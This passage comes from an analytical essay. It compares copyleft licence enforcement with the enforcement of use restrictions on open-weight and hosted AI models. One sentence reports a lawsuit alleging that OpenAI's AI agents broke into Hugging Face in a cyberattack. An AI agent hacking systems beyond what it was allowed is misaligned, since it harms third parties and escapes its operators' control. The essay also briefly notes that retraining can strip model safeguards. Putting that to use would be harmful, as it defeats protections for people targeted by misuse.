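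2. The enforcer finds another breach and demands a new promise, this time with a minimum penalty.
3. The enforcer alleges many more breaches, some based on unusual readings of the GPL, and demands the penalties. Claims of five-digit sums in euros for each breach are not rare.

Once a company has signed a promise to comply, it no longer matters whether the enforcer wrote the code in question. Hellwig lost against VMware because he could not show which code was his, a problem that a signed promise avoids. Such a promise could also help an AI developer whose weights are not protected by copyright, if the developer could persuade an integrator to sign one.

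German procedure helped McHardy as well. Courts often granted injunctions without hearing the company. He could choose which court to ask, and on appeal he could withdraw his request before a higher court ruled against him. Courts publish their decisions without names, so one target could not easily find out about the others.

The figures for his income come mostly from his opponents. Geniatech, a maker of satellite television receivers, told a court that he had acted in more than 38 cases, demanded €1.8 million in one of them, and collected over €2 million in total. The court did not check these claims. If they are right, he received very roughly €50,000 a case. IPKat (2019), a blog on intellectual property, repeated an estimate of over 80 companies in five years and several million euros. In 2017 a group of kernel developers, quoted in Slashdot's *Friendlier GPL-Enforcement Permission Proposed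 By Linux Kernel Developers*, described payments of "at least a few million Euros" over at least four years. The estimates are roughly similar, but they may all draw on the same rumours.

Geniatech was one of the few companies to resist. McHardy bought one of its receivers in July 2017 and found no source code or written offer. According to v. Welser, who represented Geniatech, the company quickly brought its products into compliance but refused to sign or pay. McHardy then obtained a broad injunction that barred Geniatech even from linking to a copy of Linux that did not meet the GPL's terms.

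The appeal court in Cologne heard the case in March 2018. Welte (2018), in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing*, reports that the judges did not regard McHardy as a joint author of Linux, which more than 15,000 people had edited without a common plan. He could object only to the use of his own contributions, and he had not shown what they were. McHardy withdrew his request and had to pay both sides' costs. Because he withdrew, the court never issued a ruling that other companies could cite. IPKat reported a year later that he was still making claims but trying to stay out of court.

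The netfilter team had suspended him by 2016, and Welte and two other netfilter developers eventually stopped him by suing him in 2020. The District Court of Mannheim's *Court Order* (2022) records their settlement, which the team published in January 2022. None of the four may now enforce copyright in Linux or in netfilter's programs unless a majority of the active netfilter team members who vote agree. If no majority agrees within two weeks, permission is denied. The rule also covers penalties under promises that companies signed years ago, and a company that receives a claim can rely on the settlement. The order does not mention repaying money that companies had already paid, and the plaintiffs bore the costs of the proceedings.

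Netfilter's *Settlement with Patrick McHardy* stresses that violators must still comply with the licence. The settlement binds only the people who signed it, so another Linux programmer could still try McHardy's method, though the Cologne hearing has shown companies how to resist it.

### Time to cure a violation

Version 2 of the GPL, which covers Linux, ends a violator's permission at once. On a strict reading, which many American lawyers accept, a violator that has fixed the problem must still get permission again from every copyright holder. This gives each of thousands of programmers some power to stop a product. Version 3 softened the rule by giving violators time to correct the breach and get their permission back.

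In October 2017 more than 100 kernel developers, including Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, promised to apply the version 3 rule to their own code. Under the *Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement* in the kernel documentation, a company that fixes a violation within 30 days of its first notice from a copyright holder permanently regains its permission. A company that stops on its own also regains it permanently if the copyright holder does not complain within 60 days. The promise binds anyone who later acquires the signatories' copyrights, so nobody can buy them to bring claims like McHardy's. It does not apply when a signatory is defending against someone else's claim.

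A month later Red Hat, IBM, Google and Facebook made a similar promise for their own code under version 2 of the GPL and older versions of the LGPL. They called it the GPL Cooperation Commitment, and about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and VMware, had joined by the end of 2018.

These promises did little about McHardy, who had prompted the kernel statement. He did not sign it, and he worked in Germany, where it changed least. Welte (2017) explained in *On the Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement* that lawyers there already believed a company gets a new licence once it stops violating the old one and obtains a fresh copy of the code. The new licence does not erase the earlier infringement, so a German enforcer can still demand a signed promise. Geniatech still faced an injunction after correcting its products.

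The promises reassure companies that they won't lose their rights to Linux over one mistake. They also limit what an honest enforcer can threaten, but less than the 30-day period for fixing violations suggests, because the Conservancy's engineers found that few violators fix everything in that time.

### Whether goodwill stopped working

After the BusyBox suit settled, the Conservancy noticed more companies stalling and concluded that education and friendly negotiation "no longer succeed". Even if the trend is real, its timing has two possible explanations. Companies may have relaxed because the Conservancy did not sue another American device seller until Vizio in 2021, or the BusyBox suit may have made willing companies hostile. Vizio's conduct fits the first explanation better. The company has spent years litigating a claim that seeks no money, so delay has cost it legal fees but has not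 increased any damages it might owe.

In May 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy tried a method against Bambu Lab, a 3D printer maker, that it expected to bring results sooner than any lawsuit could. Bambu's control software is a modified version of a competitor's AGPL program, and Bambu combined it with a networking component whose source it kept secret. Bambu also pressed a programmer, Paweł Jarczak, to take down a modified program that let owners avoid Bambu's software. The Conservancy's *Comprehensive Response to Bambu's AGPLv3 Violations* (2026) publicly accused the company of violating the license. The Conservancy also republished Jarczak's program and invited volunteers to reconstruct the missing component by reverse engineering.

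Bambu dropped its legal pressure on Jarczak, according to Notebookcheck's *Bambu Lab backtracks after SFC accuses company of AGPL violations*. Popular video makers had also attacked the company, so the Conservancy was not solely responsible. Kuhn had argued in 2014 that publicity slows a case down, but here it seems to have quickly ended the pressure on Jarczak, which embarrassed Bambu most. Getting Bambu to release the secret source code will be harder.

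Reverse engineering is becoming more practical as AI makes locked devices easier to open, a trend Gingerich has followed. It gives copyleft enforcers a remedy that doesn't require the violator's cooperation, because volunteers can write the missing code themselves. AI developers have no equivalent remedy when someone violates a use restriction, since reconstructing a police force's software wouldn't stop the force from using it to track people.

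### Whether lawsuits drive companies away from copyleft

Torvalds warned kernel developers in 2016 that lawsuits destroy the trust a project has built with companies. On this view, a manufacturer that fears a lawsuit will replace the copyleft code rather than comply more carefully. Critics of the BusyBox suits usually cite Toybox, a similar set of tools under a permissive licence.

Rob Landley, a former maintainer of BusyBox, was a plaintiff in the first American suits. He later turned against them, saying in 2012 that he knew of no line of code that BusyBox had gained from a dozen lawsuits. That year Tim Bird, an engineer at Sony, called for a replacement for BusyBox that was not under the GPL. He objected that enforcers were using BusyBox to demand source code for unrelated programs, which was indeed the Conservancy's method. Google added Toybox, which Landley wrote, to Android in 2015,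 and it now runs on billions of phones.

This is good evidence that the lawsuits made some engineers want a substitute, but much weaker evidence that the lawsuits led users to leave BusyBox. Android had never used BusyBox as its standard tool set. Toybox replaced Google's own earlier tools, which were also permissively licensed, and Google had tried from the beginning to keep GPL code out of Android above the kernel. BusyBox remains standard in OpenWrt and in Alpine Linux, a small operating system popular on servers. Nobody has counted the manufacturers that switched or asked them why.

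Landley's measure also leaves out the people the GPL is meant to serve. The source that Samsung released after the BusyBox suit added little to BusyBox, but volunteers used it to start SamyGO, which let owners of certain Samsung televisions add features such as video recording. A manufacturer that switched to Toybox usually kept Linux, which is far harder to replace, so it still owed its customers the kernel's source. Bird himself later signed the kernel developers' statement, which calls compliance critical and accepts legal action as a last resort.

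Replacing an AI model is usually easier than replacing Linux, because a company can choose among many permissively licensed models. An integrator that drops a restricted model complies with the developer's restrictions, but it can keep selling the same surveillance cameras with another model.

### How the strategies compare

Dual licensing and McHardy's claims are both commercial, but the table separates them because they had different effects. The entries on deterrence are inferences, since nobody has measured it.

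| | Community enforcement | Selling exceptions | McHardy's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance obtained | Usable source in many of the cases pursued | The buyer becomes lawful without releasing its code | Geniatech complied; the results elsewhere are mostly private |
| Who bears the cost | Mainly donors and volunteers | Buyers | The companies he targeted |
| Speed | Months or years by negotiation; much faster with a German injunction | As fast as a sale, unless the company fights | An injunction within weeks, then further demands for years |
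| Likely deterrence | Weak, because most violators wait in a queue and then pay little | Strong for companies the owner can identify | Strong for sellers of consumer devices in Germany, at least until Geniatech resisted |
| Backlash | Toybox; objections from some kernel developers | Distrust of the owner's reading of the GPL | Suspension, the 2017 statement and a lawsuit by colleagues |

McHardy's record is the clearest sign that money motivates enforcement. He pursued dozens of companies, while the Conservancy, with far more public support, had a queue of over 300 violations. His record also shows how this motive can damage the licence, because he could make more money from a company that had already signed an agreement with him if it failed to comply again.

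### A simple model of deterrence

A company that cares only about money will comply with a licence when

C < d × a × L

where C is the cost of complying, d is the chance that somebody discovers a breach, a is the chance that an enforcer then acts, and L is what the company loses if that happens. The figures below are illustrative. They assume the same product and the same chance of discovery under both strategies.

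| | Community enforcement | Commercial enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (C) | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Chance of discovery (d) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of action (a) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Loss (L) | €80,000 | €300,000 |
| Expected loss (d × a × L) | €4,800 | €72,000 |
| Cheapest choice | Wait | Comply |

The €80,000 loss from community enforcement consists of €60,000 for complying late and €20,000 for the enforcer's staff time. Complying late costs more than complying on time because, as Welte warned, the old source code may be lost and the engineers who wrote it may have left. Waiting is still cheaper for the company. Hiring more enforcement staff would not change that, because the expected loss would rise only to €24,000 even if the enforcer acted on every breach it heard about. For waiting to become the more expensive choice, the loss itself would have to exceed about €167,000. A large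 manufacturer could lose that much from an order that stops sales, but not from a bill for staff time.

Commercial enforcement deters violations in this example because the enforcer is likely to act and the loss is large. A cure period can undo this effect by cutting the loss to the €60,000 cost of late compliance. The expected loss would then be €14,400, and the company would wait. The effect can also be undone if the enforcer uses unusual readings of the licence to pursue companies that have done their best to comply. If this adds an expected cost of €30,000 for each company, complying costs €80,000 in all, more than the €72,000 for ignoring the licence. If the company can replace the copyleft code for €65,000, replacement is cheaper than either.

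The model leaves out conscience, reputation and customer demands, which presumably explain why some companies comply even when the expected penalty is tiny. Those motives are strongest when compliance is easy, as publishing source code or passing on a page of use restrictions usually is.

The camera maker C in the surveillance example can obey the ban only by giving up the product. Suppose that would cost it €5 million in profit, and that the developer has a 5% chance of discovering a breach and a 50% chance of then acting. C would obey only if it stood to lose more than €200 million when the developer acted. An injunction could stop sales after the developer found the cameras, but it would take away only the profit C had yet to earn. It would therefore not deter C from starting, even if the developer were certain to win it. To deter C, the developer would need damages or a contractual penalty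 far larger than the profit, and courts can refuse to enforce a penalty of that size.

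## What developers have done when open-weight terms were broken

No lawsuit or settlement over an open-weight model's use restrictions appears to have occurred by early December 2026, although a private settlement might have gone unreported. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model creator had sought money or an injunction for a breach of its terms. They thought there were "perfect test cases", since people were using image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, which the licences forbid.

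A new kind of licence can easily go a few years without a lawsuit. Stallman wrote the GPL in 1989, but the Sitecom ruling came 15 years later and the first American suit 18 years later. BigScience published its licence only in 2022. But the Free Software Foundation was writing to violators in the GPL's early years, while AI developers have described very few such attempts.

### Meta's attempt to contain the first Llama

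In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, and somebody soon leaked the weights. Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial repositories but, according to Henderson and Lemley, gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests.

A copyright holder can get material removed from a website without going to court by sending a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. But if the person who posted the material formally objects, the website can restore it unless the copyright holder sues. In such a lawsuit, Meta would have had to prove that it had a copyright in Llama, and it is doubtful that it had one.

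Meta had said it limited access to prevent misuse. The limit also kept competitors from using Llama commercially, so the requests served Meta's business as well as safety. The requests concerned who could have the model, and in them Meta did not accuse anyone of using it for harm.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had built a military assistant called ChatBIT on Llama, in a story carried by Daily Maverick (2024). Some of the researchers worked for the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. They claimed ChatBIT had about 90% of the abilities of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes*.

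Llama's acceptable-use policy banned military use. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but Meta announced no legal action. In a second statement, quoted in Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the company called the role of one outdated model "irrelevant" given how heavily China was investing in AI.

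The ban on military use was plainly a safety term, and the breach was easier to establish than usual, because the researchers had published what they did and a military assistant is clearly a military use. Meta still had nobody it could usefully sue, since a Chinese court was unlikely to order the army's own researchers to stop, and they already had the weights. The case fits Stallman's objection that a licence can't restrain a government, but it is much weaker evidence of what Meta would do if an American company broke the same rule.

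Within days, Meta changed the rule to let other military users, namely American defence agencies and their contractors, use Llama. A developer can waive its own restriction in this way without consulting the people the restriction was meant to protect.

### Cursor and the Kimi name

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president added that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into Kimi K2.5.

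Moonshot had released the earlier Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one extra paragraph. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes that paragraph, which required companies to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. In November 2025, Cursor announced annualised revenue of over $1 billion, well above the revenue threshold. If the same kind of term governed its use of K2.5, Cursor should have displayed the name.

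In a public message that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor rather than complaining. The message described an "authorized commercial partnership" under which Cursor accessed the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI. A separate agreement may therefore have replaced the public licence, and nobody has shown that Cursor broke either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also built its next model, Composer 2.5, on K2.5.

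The display term protects Moonshot's reputation, and Moonshot got its credit from the publicity. Its next licence, for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, protected its income more directly. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. This threshold is a twelfth of K2's, though it applies to fewer kinds of company.

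Moonshot can easily find such businesses because they advertise the models they offer. Developer A in the surveillance example could likewise require large sellers of video-analysis products to sign an agreement, but B's false label would have hidden that requirement from camera maker C.

### Takedowns of image models

Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX image generators, is the main exception to developers' inaction. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company watches for misuse by people who build on its open models and sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses. The company also provides an email address for reports. It has not published how many requests it has sent or how many succeeded, so outsiders cannot judge how well this works.

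Black Forest Labs probably has mixed motives. The licence for its larger FLUX.2 models forbids both unlawful images and commercial use, so a website that charges people to undress women in photographs breaks both terms. The company could object to such a site on commercial grounds alone, without having to prove what any particular customer made. Enforcing a business term can therefore serve a safety purpose when the harmful user is also an unlicensed seller, but it would not help against someone who makes the same pictures at home without selling them.

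In other known removals, the websites that host models enforced their own rules. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment processors. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai users organised to download the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

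Hugging Face bans sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent, but it has enforced the ban unevenly. When reporters sent it links to offending models, it removed some, left others, and did not ban the prolific uploaders they had named, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. In July 2026, some pages promoting "nudifying" services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though it is uncertain whether that contact led to their removal. Around the same time, the investigative group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on the site, and seven produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around their safeguards, according to the OECD incident database entry *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

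Unlike Moonshot's display term, these rules protect the people in the pictures. But journalists found the models, and the hosts decided what to remove. Payment processors appear to have had more influence over Civitai than any model's licence did, because the site needed them to get paid. Even so, copies of the models remained on users' computers, and the models were available on another host within weeks.

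| Episode | Rule at stake | Whom the rule mainly served | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama, 2023 | Limited access to the weights | Meta, and possibly the public | Takedown requests, then Meta gave up |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Ban on military use | The public | Meta objected publicly; no reported lawsuit |
| Cursor, 2026 | Display of the Kimi name | Moonshot | Moonshot said the use was authorised |
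| FLUX, described in 2026 | Bans on unlawful images and commercial use | Victims and Black Forest Labs | Takedown requests; results unpublished |
| Civitai, 2025 | The host's ban on models of real people | The people depicted | Models removed, then uploaded elsewhere |
| Hugging Face, up to 2026 | The host's ban on sexual deepfakes | The people depicted | Some models removed, others left |

### Why a developer might leave its terms unenforced

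Henderson and Lemley attribute the lack of lawsuits to uncertainty over whether the terms are valid. They doubt that cost explains it, because many of the developers are among the world's largest companies, some lawyers would probably take serious cases for free, and a court might make the loser pay the winner's fees.

That uncertainty also gives developers a reason not to sue. If Meta sued and a judge ruled that its weights had no copyright, it would become clear how few people the licence binds. Without such a ruling, the terms may still deter cautious companies, and they are useful in politics. When a US government agency asked in 2024 whether open models might worsen inequality in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to the uses that Llama 2's policy forbids.

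The developer would also pay for a lawsuit that benefits others. Suppose A sues C over the surveillance cameras and wins. People on the street gain some privacy, but A has spent money, drawn attention to a harmful use of its own model, and perhaps scared other integrators into choosing a competitor's model. If A sues over unpaid commercial use instead, it may gain a paying customer. Under the deterrence model, few users would comply with a ban that the developer seldom enforces, even if every breach were easy to find.

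A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake has a much stronger motive than the developer to enforce the image generator's licence. But she owns no copyright in the generator and has no contract with its developer, so, like the buyers of Vizio televisions, she would have to persuade a court that the licence gave her a right to enforce it.

Public authorities don't need such a right to sue. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's unfair-competition law.

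Premise 4 therefore looks weaker for AI than for copyleft. A few determined Linux programmers could enforce the GPL while the rest stayed silent. A typical open-weight model has one developer, and if that developer doesn't want to act, there may be nobody else who can.

### Whether AI licences could have their own Conservancy

A non-profit could specialise in enforcing AI use restrictions, as the Software Freedom Conservancy does for copyleft, but none appears to do so. The RAIL Initiative comes closest, but its volunteers work mainly on the licences. The Free Software Foundation opposes use restrictions altogether.

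Some organisations are willing to litigate over AI. In September 2026 a public-interest law non-profit sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI called the suit meritless. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the non-profit accuses OpenAI of violating California law. It is not enforcing a model's licence, which would require rights from the developer.

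A developer could transfer its copyright, if it has one, as many programmers have done for the Free Software Foundation's GNU project. It could not transfer the right to sue alone, because American law lets only the owner of an exclusive right, such as the right to copy or distribute, sue for infringement. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit held that Righthaven, a company that sued people for reposting newspaper articles, could not sue because it did not own the copyrights. The newspaper's publisher had kept control of them.

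Few commercial developers would give a non-profit that much control over a model that was very expensive to train, along with the power to sue their customers. Universities and non-profit laboratories are more likely donors because they have fewer sales to protect, but their models may not be the most concerning ones.

A developer could keep its copyright and name the non-profit in the licence as entitled to enforce the use restrictions. This would avoid much of the doubt about who may sue that arose in the Vizio case. The non-profit could then bring contract claims even if copyright did not protect the weights, but only against those who had accepted the licence.

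In one respect, violations would be easier to find than with a hosted model, because an AI non-profit could download the weights and run fingerprint tests without the developer's help. Proving what people did with the model would take investigators, and donors would probably have to pay them, as they do at the Software Freedom Conservancy. The non-profit could share investigators among several developers, but the developers would first have to agree on similar restrictions.

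Some independence in enforcement would be valuable, because a developer may excuse violations by its best customers. A non-profit with its own right to enforce the licence could still act, as long as the licence did not let the developer waive the restriction on its own.

### What a violator could still put right

A router maker can fix a GPL violation by publishing the complete source, and a company that broke a flow-down clause can restore the restrictions and tell the people it supplied.

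A harmful use is much harder to undo. D can stop following people through the city and delete the recordings, but it can't restore their lost privacy or the years someone may have spent in prison because of a false match. The maker of a sexual deepfake can delete the original, but thousands of copies may remain online.

A 30-day cure period encourages a distributor to restore missing terms quickly, and the delay does little harm. The same period would let an organisation that is tracking people continue for a month after the first complaint. A developer could therefore allow a cure period for paperwork but require harmful uses to stop at once, and restore permission only after the user had deleted the data and informed the people affected.

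Revoking the licence would do little to stop someone determined to keep using the model. Stable Diffusion's licence reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but the developer has no connection to a copy running on somebody's own computer. An injunction would be a stronger deterrent, since ignoring a court can lead to fines or prison.

Contract damages normally compensate a party to the contract, so if a licensor won damages from a licensee, the money would go to the licensor and not to the people harmed. A licence could require fixed payments to victims or a fund for them, but nobody appears to have tested such a clause in an AI licence.

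### The move to MIT and Apache licences

Some of the best-known developers have dropped use restrictions instead of enforcing them. The licence DeepSeek (2023) wrote for its early models borrowed from the RAIL family and banned military use. In January 2025 the company released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence. DeepSeek explained in its release notice that this was for "clear open access" and invited people to distil and commercialise the model freely. Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* translates a press release that also stressed the freedom to train other models on R1's answers.

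Google made the same move a year later. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* had incorporated a separate list of prohibited uses, which bound people who modified the model as well as those who ran it. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google announced that the new version would use Apache 2.0 to give developers "well-understood terms" for changing and reusing it. This addresses a real complaint, since users often ask what AI licences permit.

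OpenAI has licensed its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 since their release in August 2025, so the licence did not replace a stricter one. OpenAI promoted it as a way to build freely, without copyleft obligations or patent risk.

The three companies wanted more people to use their models, and a familiar licence helps because potential users' lawyers have usually approved it already. None of the three gave failed enforcement as its reason for dropping use restrictions. Doubts about whether such restrictions are valid may have made them easier to give up, but nothing in the announcements shows this. A developer that had never enforced a restriction also lost little by dropping it.

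Not every developer has loosened its licences. Moonshot's became stricter between K2 and K3, though the terms Willison quotes protect Moonshot's business rather than the public. Black Forest Labs uses a non-commercial licence for most of its FLUX.2 models and Apache 2.0 for the smallest ones. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to FLUX models generally, so users of the smallest models face the same conflict between a permissive licence and a separate policy as users of Alibaba's Qwen.

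### Removing abilities before release

A developer can also try to limit what a model can do. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to fears that increasingly independent AI could accelerate hacking. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers had found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

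*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models tried to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. It succeeded on this test, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the uncut version would have scored above it. But one developer's restraint has a limited effect, since an attacker could download the DeepSeek model instead.

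Black Forest Labs reports larger reductions for sexual images. It filtered pornography out of its training data and then trained the FLUX.2 models further to suppress certain concepts. In tests by an outside firm, Cinder, this further training reduced successful attempts to produce illegal or non-consensual images by 77% to 98%. The tests did not cover retraining the model to undo the changes, which a determined abuser would try.

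Technical measures have a serious weakness, because users can retrain the model. Henderson and Lemley, who want developers to rely more on technical measures than on licence terms, cite research in which removing 3% of a model's weights disabled its safeguards. That research concerned models trained to refuse requests they could still fulfil. Restoring an ability that Moonshot had kept out of training would mean teaching it to the model, which should take more data and skill, though Moonshot's test did not measure how much.

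These limits apply to C and D as well as to B, even if someone has replaced the licence with the word "MIT", and they work without an investigator or a plaintiff. But they apply whatever the user's purpose, so security staff lose some of the same help as criminals do. A surveillance ban is even harder to build into a model, because harmless kinds of video analysis need the same ability to pick out people.

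## Restrictions on hosted models and restrictions backed by statute

Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so nobody in B's position can upload the model again under a false label. Customers also have to open an account and accept terms, which removes most of the doubt about whether they agreed. The developer can stop serving a customer who breaks the rules even if it has no copyright in the weights, a power that a GPL author lacks once a program has been released.

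### How terms pass from the developer to the user

Suppose developer A hosts its model instead of releasing it. Camera maker C buys access through a cloud company and builds a video-analysis service, and police force D subscribes to that service. A's restrictions have to reach D through the cloud company and C.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the seller of Claude there, and anyone who uses Claude on Bedrock agrees to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic therefore has a contract with a company that builds an application on Claude, even if the company gets Claude through AWS.

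Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* then extend the rules to the application company's customers. Under clause D.2, "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with" the terms. These include Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which lists forbidden uses and covers "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". The policy bans both tracking people without their consent and building or improving surveillance tools, so it would apply to C as well as D.

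Clause D.2 doesn't explicitly require C to copy the policy into its contract with D, but other clauses give it reason to. C is responsible for everything that happens under its account, and Anthropic can suspend C if any of its users breaks the policy. If an outsider sues Anthropic over a forbidden use by D, C has to pay for the defence and any judgment. A 2024 Anthropic contract for customers on Google's cloud required only "reasonable efforts" from customers to make their users comply.

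OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, state that "Your use of OpenAI services must follow these Usage Policies". They ban real-time biometric identification in public spaces, and any law-enforcement use without OpenAI's approval. The wording that extends them to end users is in a separate contract, OpenAI's services agreement. Under its May 2025 version, the customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" use the service in a way that violates the policies. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) go further for one feature, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and "must require End Users to comply" with the same rules. That requirement is the closest match to paragraph 5 of BigScience's licence.

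D may still have made no promise to the developer. xAI's business terms, for example, rule out "any direct contractual relationship" between xAI and its customers' users. If A sued D for breach of contract, it could face the same difficulty as an open-weight developer. But A has less need to sue. OpenAI's agreement, for example, lets OpenAI ask the customer to suspend an offending user. If the customer does not act promptly, OpenAI can suspend the user.

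### What a host can see and do

| | Copyleft licensor | Open-weight developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its direct customers | Rarely | Only people who accept terms on its own download page | Usually, through their accounts |
| Sees what people do with the work | No | No | Sees requests and answers, if someone keeps them |
| Can block a single request | No | Only through training, which users can undo | Yes |
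| Can end access without a court | No | No | Yes |

Logs make the biggest difference. Private surveillance and weapons work are among the hardest uses for outsiders to detect, yet Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a chapter of case studies on each. It covers operations that Anthropic found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included commercial spyware vendors, and some were building systems to identify and monitor dissidents. No copyleft enforcer or open-weight developer could have found these projects by buying a product and taking it apart. However, Anthropic included only the cases it considered most notable, and nobody can count the operations it missed.

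Hosts can also give different customers different levels of access. Anthropic blocks some requests automatically and lets security and biology researchers apply for looser limits. Customers must answer reasonable questions about who they are and what they use the service for. An open-weight developer that removes hacking skills from a model removes them for everyone, whereas a host can restore some of them for a verified security team.

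Anthropic can suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules, and its terms exclude liability for the customer's losses. Ending the contract for a breach takes longer, because Anthropic must first give the customer 30 days to fix the problem. After a suspension, the customer has to decide whether to start a dispute, whereas a copyleft enforcer has to persuade a judge before anything happens.

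Like an injunction, a suspension takes away only C's future profit. But it costs A far less than a lawsuit, so A can act against many more violators.

### How many accounts hosts ban

Anthropic publishes figures every six months. The first two rows below come from its February 2025 and August 2025 transparency pages. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for programmers, quotes the third. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports the fourth from a page that Anthropic updated in July 2026.

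| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last of these periods. No copyleft organisation has acted on a similar scale; the Software Freedom Conservancy's whole queue was a few hundred violations. But a ban is a much smaller step than a lawsuit. One person can open many accounts, and the totals don't distinguish someone building a weapon from someone using Claude in an unsupported country. They also don't show what share of violators Anthropic caught.

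The higher success rate on appeal could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Either way, the 42,000 reversals in six months show that fast enforcement also harms honest users. When a host wrongly suspends an application company, all of that company's customers lose the service too.

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a better idea of how much rule-breaking a host can overlook. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who violated Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it limited or ended their access. Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September and expects the share to fall. It also warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth.

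A host therefore has mixed motives. It earns money from a violator until it acts, and it earns more from a large violator than a small one. But it also knows it will be blamed for a scandal, and it can act without paying a lawyer. Anthropic reported the figure and predicted a loss of revenue, which suggests that it does enforce its rules against paying customers, although the filing did not name them.

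### Where the host's control runs out

Anthropic warned investors that some banned users could return through replacement accounts. Others may buy access from a reseller who mixes many people's requests in one account, so the host sees a single customer with varied interests. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, and OpenAI's agreement bans trading in the keys that programs use to log in. Since November OpenAI has also required prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. An ordinary application built on a model, such as C's, does not need this approval.

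The company that wrote a model's use restrictions may not hold the logs of its use. According to the European edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic for two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days and scans it for abuse. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic that an automatic filter has flagged. AWS does not share the retained material with the developers. If C reached A's model through Bedrock, A would depend on AWS to notice D's surveillance.

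Some customers can arrange for no logs to be kept. Eligible users of OpenAI's models on Bedrock can ask for zero retention, and AWS has exempted some large customers from retention of Fable traffic until the end of 2026. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but a customer with sensitive data and a forbidden purpose would want it too. Without logs, the main remaining safeguard would be filters that check each request in real time.

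Logs can also be ambiguous. A request to find one person across several cameras looks much the same whether police are following a protester or searching for a lost child. A host can ask the customer which it is, but may have no way to check the answer.

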